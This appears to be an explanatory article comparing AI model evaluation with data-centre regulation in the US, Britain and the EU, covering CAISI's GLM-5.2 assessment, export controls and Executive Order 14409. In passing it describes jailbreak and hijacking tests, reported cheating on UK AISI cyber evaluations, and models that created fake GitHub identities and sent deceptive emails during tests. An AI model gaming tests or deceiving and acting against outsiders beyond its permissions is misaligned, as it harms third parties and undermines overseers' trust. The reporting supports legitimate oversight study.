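# AI model evaluation and data-centre regulation as separate regulatory functions

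## What model evaluation and data-centre regulation each examine

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) through two functions that public debate often treats as one. Model evaluation tests an AI model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Data-centre regulation, or facility regulation, sets rules for the physical side of the industry: the buildings, the chips in them, the power they draw, their security and their customers. The two functions are related because developers need large amounts of hardware to make the most capable models. An official who worries about a model may therefore look to the data centre where it was made, and an official who licenses a data centre may face questions about the model. People disagree about whether governments should keep the functions apart, connect them or merge them, and much of the disagreement depends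 on what each function examines.

### Models, clusters and buildings

A modern AI model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software feeds the model a piece of data, measures the error in its prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across a vast body of text, images or code. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into two phases, development and deployment. In development, engineers design, train and enhance the model, and training uses most of the computation. In deployment, people use the model, and many copies can run at once.

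Inference is the process of running a trained model to answer a request. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but popular models serve hundreds of millions of people. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, notes that the total computation used for inference can exceed the total for training by several orders of magnitude. Training tends to happen in one place over a limited period, usually on a supercomputer, whereas each answer comes from a copy of the model that can run on separate hardware.

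*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) distinguishes a data centre's computer hardware from the infrastructure that supports it (power supply, cooling, network links, backup generators and security). A computing cluster is a set of chips with connections fast enough for them to work on one task together, and one data centre may hold several clusters. A typical new data centre in 2023 had a power capacity of about 20 megawatts, enough for a cluster of about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The largest AI sites have since far exceeded that capacity. Outsiders often use megawatts to estimate computing capacity because operators rarely publish the speed of their hardware. These estimates are rough, since each generation of chips does more computation with the same amount of electricity.

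The units FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on the kind of number computers use for decimals, and a count of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster works. The journal article compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. A cluster that sustains 10¹⁹ FLOP/s needs 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster ten times as fast finishes the same run in under twelve days without producing a bigger model.

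FLOP measures the total computation used to develop a model, while FLOP/s measures how fast equipment can compute. A model's FLOP count depends on which computation is included. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. The EU AI Act also counts the computation used for fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and for generating synthetic training data.

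### An evaluation, step by step

A good example of a model evaluation is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on July 8, 2026, three weeks after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a model-testing unit inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that a presidential order of September 2026 directed departments to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", and the unit's website now calls it CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The evaluations discussed here carry the older name.

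An evaluator first needs access to the model. Some developers publish their model's weights, which anyone can then download, run and modify. Others keep the weights private and let people use the model only through an interface the developer controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses this distinction to sort the models it compares. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so CAISI didn't need permission to test it. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version of the weights because that seemed to be the version Z.ai serves to users. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake was distorting the results.

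Evaluators of closed models depend on the developer for access. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Such agreements are voluntary. Limited access narrows what an evaluator can find. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, when its weights were not yet public. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests. Their overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error was wider than for other models.

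The evaluator next decides which risks to test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which introduces a draft guide for evaluators, puts defining the objective and picking benchmarks first, before running them and then analysing and reporting the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The unit's description of its work, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it towards "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

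CAISI measured GLM-5.2's general ability in mathematics, science and software, and tested its cyberattack capability in more depth. One of the cyber tests, ExploitBench, gives the model 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. CAISI tested biology less thoroughly, checking whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive questions, and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right.

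Much of the skill in evaluating a model is in elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. A low score may mean that the model cannot do a task, or only that the tester prompted it badly. CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends, and found that leaving out Z.ai's suggested prompt cut scores on the mathematics tests by 5 to 10%. For longer tasks, it ran the model inside an agent program, which lets a model use tools and act over many steps, and set a limit, such as 300 messages for each ExploitBench task.

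UK AISI has found that raising the limit on computation during a test changes both a model's measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to be improving. Small differences in set-up may also explain why GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the Kimi K3 report two weeks later, though neither document accounts for the gap.

A raw score means little alone, so the evaluator compares it with something. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with earlier models, using a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

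pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is one half. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, and plotted ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. The method can compare models that did not all take the same tests. By this measure, GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. On cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

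The Kimi K3 report, unlike the GLM-5.2 assessment, includes a comparison with people. Its test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies mainly to small, weakly defended systems. "Uplift" studies make a different human comparison, measuring how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. NIST has a draft guide to these studies out for public comment until February 2027.

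Safeguards need separate tests from ability, with a different set-up. CAISI measured ability using versions of the American models with some protective filters switched off, then switched the filters back on to measure safeguards as an ordinary customer would encounter them. It sent each model 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, first unaltered and then with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a refusal. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, but it refused none of the ten attack-building tasks that CAISI gave it without overtly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

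CAISI treated these figures as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals entirely. Separate tests covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

As the last step, CAISI published a report giving its scores with margins of error, its budgets and hardware, and a warning that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. It compared its findings with the developer's claims where there were any. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that could not have leaked into training data. Z.ai had published nothing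 on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards. The report contains findings but no orders, and the weights had already been free to download for three weeks when it appeared.

### Five kinds of facility regulation

Facility regulation is a set of rules with different purposes, several of them much older than AI. The American examples below differ in legal status, and some never took effect.

The most familiar data-centre rules concern land, power and the environment. Planning and pollution law applies to data centres much as it does to other industrial buildings, and legislators have begun to add requirements specific to data centres. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a proposed federal bill that would require new facilities to file estimates of their water use, electricity use and backup power at least 180 days before opening, with penalties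 of up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to comply.

Security rules are meant to keep intruders out of the building and its networks. They matter more for AI than for most other things data centres hold, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Governments can impose security duties through the licences operators need for chips. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that when the US administration authorised chip exports to certain Middle Eastern countries, it attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to any licences.

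Export controls on chips are the strictest of the five in American practice. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, issued a rule that covers the use of chips as well as their shipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said it issued the rule because a company that cannot buy the chips could otherwise rent time on them in a third country.

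Governments can use cluster reporting to learn where large amounts of computing power are. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The order set the initial threshold for clusters in operations per second (10²⁰ FLOP/s) and a separate threshold for models in total operations (10²⁶ FLOP).

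Customer identification is modelled on the know-your-customer rule in banking. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign person who opens or keeps an account with them. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

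An official could administer all five kinds of rule without ever running a model. Customer identification comes closest to examining the model because it can link a named customer to a rented cluster, but the customer's name and the chip-hours billed don't show how the model performs when tested.

### Instruments, skills and failures

| | Model evaluation | Facility regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Object examined | A set of weights, together with its settings and safeguards | A site, its chips and power supply, its operator and its customers |
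| Moment of intervention | Shortly before or after a model's release, and again for each new version | Before construction, when chips ship, when a customer signs up; afterwards through periodic reports |
| Evidence used | Test scores, refusal rates, transcripts of what the model did | Permits, meter readings, licence applications, ownership records, customer files, inspections |
| Usual legal power | Access by agreement and published findings; only some laws compel access | Permits, licences, compulsory reports, fines |
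| Skills needed | Machine learning, statistics, test design, expertise in cyberattack and biology | Electrical and environmental engineering, planning law, export licensing, security inspection, tracing of company ownership |
| What a failure looks like | A dangerous ability goes unnoticed, a score is wrong, or the test itself does harm | Chips reach a barred user, weights are stolen, the local grid or water supply cannot cope |

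The skills overlap at one point. CAISI had to run GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, so its staff had to know how to serve a large model on a cluster. A testing body with that knowledge can use a data centre competently but may not be able to inspect one. Conversely, an export-licensing officer who can trace a chain of shell companies has no particular advantage in judging whether a model's attack code works.

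UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, meaning that models reached the scored goal by a route the test's designers had not intended. A score obtained that way can overstate what a model can do, just as testing with too small a budget can understate it. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that models from both companies took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during the institute's cyber tests, after which the institute changed its protocols. For that episode at least, the evaluator's own computing environment needed better containment, and securing such an environment is closer to a facility regulator's work than to a statistician's.

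### Why a model and a building do not match

A data centre can hold several models, and the same model can be held in several data centres, so a file on a building cannot double as a file on a model.

A single data centre runs many models, and Pilz and Heim point out that it may also host banking, video or ordinary web services. They gave up on dividing the industry into AI and non-AI parts. They estimate that about 40% of data centres are shared buildings, where one company supplies the power and cooling and others bring the hardware, which they may then rent out online to their own customers. Lawmakers who want to regulate "AI data centres" therefore have to decide which buildings count. A bill from Senator Mark Warner, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), sets the threshold at 20% of capacity, so a building could count as an AI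 data centre even if 80% of its capacity were used for something else.

One model may use many buildings. Developers usually train on hardware in one place because sending data between distant chips slows the work, but Sastry and colleagues define a cluster as any amount of computing that works as a single system, even if its parts are geographically scattered. After training, providers routinely run copies of a popular model in whichever data centres have capacity, and the people using it can be anywhere. BIS wrote its November rule to close this gap.

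The third difficulty is that a model can be copied and run elsewhere. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, made GLM-5.2, and within weeks an American agency was running it on American servers without querying Z.ai's own service. The records of the data centre where Z.ai trained the model would not show that copy. Theft would have a similar effect, but fewer people would know about it. A copy may also behave differently from the original, since whoever holds it can change the settings, retrain it or remove its refusals. This affects evaluators too, because a result obtained on one copy with its filters on may not describe another copy with its filters off.

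AI models also change faster than data centres. NIST records that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, fifty-nine days after GLM-5.2. A data centre takes longer than that to build and stays in use through many generations of models, most of them not yet designed when the planning authority approves the site.

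## Which bodies do each job in the United States, Britain and the European Union

In the United States, no single official oversees a frontier model from the planning of its data centre to its release. Local, state and federal bodies each control one part of the process. In a hypothetical case, an operator wants to build a 100-megawatt data centre on farmland in Ohio, fill it with Nvidia chips and rent all of it to an AI company, which will train a frontier model there.

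A site of that size is big enough to matter to people who worry about models. Pilz and Heim's figures imply room for about 80,000 H100 chips, each with a top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the arithmetic that training requires. If the company achieves 40% of that speed in practice, the cluster sustains

80,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

and completes a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days. President Biden's revoked order set its reporting threshold for models at that size. EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at a tenth of it.

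### Land, electricity and federal permits

The data-centre operator goes first to local government. In Ohio, a city, county or township decides through its zoning rules whether farmland may become an industrial site. Officials consider noise, traffic, drainage and the distance to the nearest houses, and neighbours can speak at a public hearing. The local body can refuse the project or impose conditions. It has no authority over what the tenant computes, because zoning law treats a data centre as the same use of land whether it trains an AI model or stores hospital records. The state environmental agency issues a separate air permit for the backup diesel generators.

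Electricity is usually the harder problem. A state utility commission regulates the monopoly companies that deliver power, and it approves the prices and terms they offer to very large customers. In July 2025 Ohio's commission approved special terms for new data centres above 25 megawatts in the territory of AEP Ohio, one of the state's utilities. For up to 12 years, these customers must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. The rule protects households from paying for lines and substations that a failed project would leave idle. To apply it, the utility and the commission need to know the site's peak demand, its construction schedule and whether its owner can pay, but they don't need information about the model. If the operator wants to build its own gas plant of 50 megawatts or more, the Ohio Power Siting Board must approve it.

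The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees long-distance transmission and wholesale power markets, but it doesn't license data centres. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked it to write rules for connecting customers above 20 megawatts directly to the transmission grid. Such rules would give it more influence over large data centres, but its concerns would still be the reliability of the grid and who pays for it.

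A data-centre project on private land may need no major federal permit. Federal agencies become involved if the builders would fill wetlands, threaten a protected species, use federal land or take federal money. Executive Order 14318, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, is meant to speed up those cases. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), by the law firm Akin, lists it as one of three orders that accompanied the administration's AI Action Plan.

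The order defines a data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data production. Such a project qualifies for faster treatment if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. The imagined site, at exactly 100 megawatts, falls just outside the definition, so its operator would have an obvious reason to add another megawatt to qualify.

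Qualifying projects get several kinds of help. Agencies are to presume that federal financial aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a full environmental review. The federal Permitting Council can put the project on a public timetable, which makes delays visible. The order directs the Environmental Protection Agency to revise rules that slow construction, and it directs the departments that hold federal land to offer suitable sites. It does not change local zoning or state utility law. It uses AI training to decide which buildings qualify, but it sets no test for the models trained in them.

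### Chips at home and inspections abroad

An American operator ordinarily doesn't need a BIS licence to buy chips for a data centre in the United States, because the chips don't leave the country. No federal rule requires the operator to report the finished cluster either. Biden's order required such reports, but that duty ended with the order, and a reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 did not replace it.

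The same data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would need approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the start, and American officials might later walk through it. One way they can get the right to do so is through BIS's end-use checks, which are visits to foreign buyers of controlled goods. An officer can visit before BIS grants a licence to see whether the buyer is genuine, and return after delivery to see whether the goods are where the buyer promised to keep them. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the agency called these checks "a critical element" of its work and put its defence-related funding for the year at $239 million, about twice the 2024 level.

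A foreign company can also apply to become a "validated end user", a standing approval that replaces separate licences for each shipment. It must agree in advance to let American officials visit and check that it is meeting the conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened this status to data centres in autumn 2024. In January 2025 it issued a much larger rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, which would have built a worldwide system of chip quotas around such approvals. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

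Large approvals since then have come as individual authorisations. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared sales of advanced chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, with the security and reporting requirements that Morgan Lewis describes. American export law keeps licence details confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a particular authorisation gives inspectors a right of entry, how often they may visit, or whether they may look at the operator's customer records.

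Inspectors also need the host government's cooperation, since American officials have no authority abroad. BIS responds to a refusal with trade penalties. Under a policy of October 2022, if a host government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS starts to place the company on a list of buyers it cannot verify. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. Inspection is in effect a condition of sale, and BIS has strong leverage because the buyer wants more chips.

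A data-centre inspection of this kind can confirm that the chips are present, the doors and networks are secure, and the named customers are the real ones, but someone would still have to test the model.

### From training to release

The AI company in Ohio can train its model for 36 days without telling any federal official. State law may require some paperwork. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million. It does not require them to give the state a model to test.

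CAISI is likely to be the first federal body to examine a model itself, but only if the developer agrees. In 2025 the Department of Commerce gave CAISI its present remit, which is to be the AI industry's main point of contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. Under its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI evaluates frontier models before their public release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). It can't demand access to a model, delay its release or fine its developer, and it has no role in data-centre building permits or electricity contracts.

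The word "unclassified" in CAISI's remit has mattered more since June 2026, when the president gave intelligence and security agencies their own testing role.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2, 2026), puts three bodies in charge of a new way of assessing frontier models: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

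The three bodies first develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capability and set a threshold on it. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines whether a model crosses the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, and can give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will receive the model early to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

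The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Several news reports mistakenly describe them as 30 days before public release, which may come much later or never. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an earlier draft that the president declined to sign had a 90-day window.

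Trump's 2026 AI order only partly resembles the mandatory Biden-era arrangement that he revoked on his first day in office, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) presents the two as close. Biden's order required developers to report on large training runs and share the results of their own safety tests. Under the 2026 order, government testers can work with the model directly and could learn much more, but developers may legally decline.

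Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, however, and the administration appears to have used one of them. Londoño (2026), a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, cites the export controls that the government imposed on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a case of officials judging a model unsafe for release. The example appears in passing in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, which argues that secrecy invites suspicion of such decisions. Export law covers software and technology as well as goods, so BIS, an agency most often discussed in connection with chips, can affect a model's release more directly than either of the bodies that test models.

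The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on October 9, 2026, Mingyan Liu argues that with no qualified outsider in the process, nobody can catch a technical mistake. Liu also objects that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether a company deserved early access to a powerful model or was unfairly left out.

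The text supports most of this. The Treasury and CISA share the work of developing the benchmark, and the director must consult several officials, but none of them has a vote. A wrong decision would have modest legal consequences, since a covered model's developer may still decline to take part, but the practical consequences could be larger. If the benchmark understates a model's ability, as it can when elicitation is poor, the government will not ask to see a model it should examine.

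Liu would leave the final decision with the agencies but have an independent assessor carry out a review first. The candidates are federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which already have secure premises and cleared staff. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. Those contracts also limit the centres' independence. The centres take no money from AI developers, which protects them from financial pressure from developers, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

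### What changed between August and December 2026

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They presented it to AI companies at the White House on August 4 but did not publish it, so outsiders know about it only through people who were briefed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art capabilities" nor "national security risks" was clearly defined. Companies are to submit nearly finished models. A mix of officials reviews them, with no single agency in charge.

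From what has been reported, the framework seems to leave out the imagined model if the company plans to publish its weights, even though Chinese open-weight models are the ones that most worry Washington. If the company keeps the weights private and submits the model, the reviewers reportedly hold it in a high-security environment, log all access and limit use by the company's own employees. The testing scheme therefore includes a rule about physical and network security. That rule also touches on what a company does with a powerful model before anyone outside has it, which most evaluations miss.

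Critics with different politics disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Londoño accepts that officials should keep the dangerous details of cyber tests secret, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. That distinction seems right, because an attacker could exploit a test question but would gain little from knowing what "state-of-the-art" means. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and a month later Liu still had no public definition of a covered model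 to work from.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Chris Fall had become director of CAISI after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days in the post. Reports emerged in June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and Senator Budd wrote to the White House about these reports (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department. Khanna (2026) cited press reports that the White House had removed both directors, that CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements, and that it had been blocked from publishing assessments.

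Any ban on publishing was incomplete, because CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment and the joint report on Kimi K3 both appeared in July, after the first reports of a ban. Both concern Chinese models, so they don't show whether CAISI can publish an unwelcome result about an American company that gave it access under an agreement.

On September 29 the president signed two documents that news coverage sometimes confused. One was the order that renamed AI in federal documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that the order keeps the existing legal definition, though the president's science adviser was given 60 days to draft a new one for Congress to consider. The order gave CAISI no additional power over developers.

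The other document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The accord creates no regulatory duty and assigns none of the four layers to a government body.

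Trump called the tech companies' accord to "self-police" AI development "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. The companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they signed. The same meeting covered data centres, and according to Trump the executives agreed to reduce energy costs or give more money to local schools. These promises address a different public complaint from the one about dangerous models, and neither set of promises gives a regulator anything to enforce.

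None of this gave an American evaluator the power to compel access. In December 2026 the company in Ohio can still release its model without showing it to CAISI or the NSA. If it wants a review, it can seek one from CAISI under an agreement, through the unpublished framework, or from a private auditor under the accord. Members of Congress have proposed firmer measures, including the FRONTIER Act, which would place oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal system. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department run an evaluation programme. Hawley, who supported the June order but said "I would go farther," wants to make the programme mandatory.

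### Britain

Britain's evaluator is in much the same legal position as CAISI. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Parliament has never given it the power to enter a company, demand a model or delay a release. It works through agreements with developers.

UK AISI can get considerable access to models by agreement with their developers. When it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it worked with key cyber-safety classifiers switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. It also gave the models internet access. During these tests, the models acted against outsiders. Nolan counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, including creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails to people who maintain real software. The institute attributed the actions to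 a few connected behaviours. No statute granted this depth of access or set out how the institute should contain the models.

If the operator moved its 100-megawatt project to England, it would apply to the local council for planning permission. A minister can take over the decision on an important application, and a developer can ask to use the national system for major infrastructure instead. The Environment Agency would issue a permit for the backup generators. The National Energy System Operator manages the queue for connections to the transmission grid, while Ofgem, the energy regulator, oversees the network companies and what they may charge. As in Ohio, officials have to consider land use, air pollution and the electricity grid.

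In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside services such as energy and water. The designation brings government help in preparing for and recovering from emergencies, but it is administrative and creates no inspector or fines. Enforceable duties need legislation, which ministers introduced in November 2025 as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill applies to data centres of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if a company runs the site only for itself. It gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, a role in supervising their security and incident reporting. The duties concern the security and continuity of the service, so an operator could meet them all while a customer trained a dangerous model in its data centre.

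Britain has one compulsory power that covers both data centres and AI companies. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers of certain stakes in AI or data infrastructure businesses must notify the government, which can block the purchase. The power applies to changes of ownership, so officials could stop a hostile buyer from acquiring a British AI company, but they have no general authority to examine the models that company has trained.

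### The European Union

The first evaluator that the AI company in Ohio is legally required to deal with may be in Brussels. The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider places on the European market, wherever the provider trained them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. At the Ohio cluster's speed, the training run passes that threshold before the end of its fourth day.

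The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. It can first require documents and information from the provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if there is reason to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access for the evaluation through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. A provider that refuses access or breaks its duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

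These powers apply only to models the Act covers, so the AI Office can do much less about a model that a company keeps to itself or offers only outside Europe. Voluntary agreements also remain useful. PPC Land reports that on June 1, 2026 the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model that had worried officials on both sides of the Atlantic since April. The Commission negotiated this access while its compulsory powers were still two months away.

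Data-centre regulation in the European Union is mainly national. Local and national authorities grant planning permission, and national regulators and grid companies decide on electricity supply. Policies differ widely between member states. Ireland's energy regulator, for example, decided in December 2025 that new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand.

EU law also imposes common duties on data centres. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires those with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing demand to report their energy and water use each year, and the Commission collects the figures in a European database. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity covers companies that provide data-centre services. National authorities can inspect the larger ones on site, order security audits and impose fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever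 is higher. Running a data centre for its own use does not make a company a provider under NIS2, so two identical buildings can have different supervisors depending on whether the owner rents out the machines. The AI Act applies to data centres only by requiring providers of the riskiest models to protect the infrastructure that holds them.

### Consent and compulsion

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
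|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates frontier models | CAISI; the NSA, Treasury and CISA for classified cyber tests | UK AISI | AI Office |
| How they reach a closed model | With the developer's consent | With the developer's consent | By consent, or by order once the AI Act applies to the model |
| Who can restrict a release | Neither evaluator; BIS through export controls | Not the evaluator | The Commission, for the European market |
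| Who approves the site | City, county or township | Local council or minister | Local or national planning authority |
| Who oversees its electricity | State utility commission, with a federal role in transmission | Ofgem and the National Energy System Operator | National regulators and grid operators |
| Who oversees its security | No dedicated federal regulator; BIS for exported chips | Ofcom, under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | National authorities under NIS2 |

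In all three systems, the people who approve buildings can refuse permission. A township in Ohio can block a data centre worth billions of dollars because of its generators, but CAISI can't require access to the model the data centre was built to train. This is because governments have regulated land, pollution and electricity for generations but began testing frontier models only in 2023. Anyone who wants to control models quickly will therefore find that the available powers apply to buildings and chips.

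Among the evaluators, only the AI Office can compel access. CAISI, the NSA and UK AISI depend on the developer's consent, unless it publishes its weights so that anyone may test them. Compulsion matters most when a developer has something to hide, because it is then least likely to volunteer access. Compulsion is less effective at securing what a willing company can offer: help from its engineers, special versions with filters removed and early warning of new models. But an evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Even when a developer cooperates, the evaluator's own government can withhold the results from the public, as the reported limits on CAISI's publications suggest.

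## The case for separate regulators

Some people would keep the division of work among CAISI, BIS, the utility commissions and the zoning boards, even though nobody designed it as a single system. They argue that models and data centres harm different people in different ways, and that an agency in charge of both would do at least one of the jobs badly.

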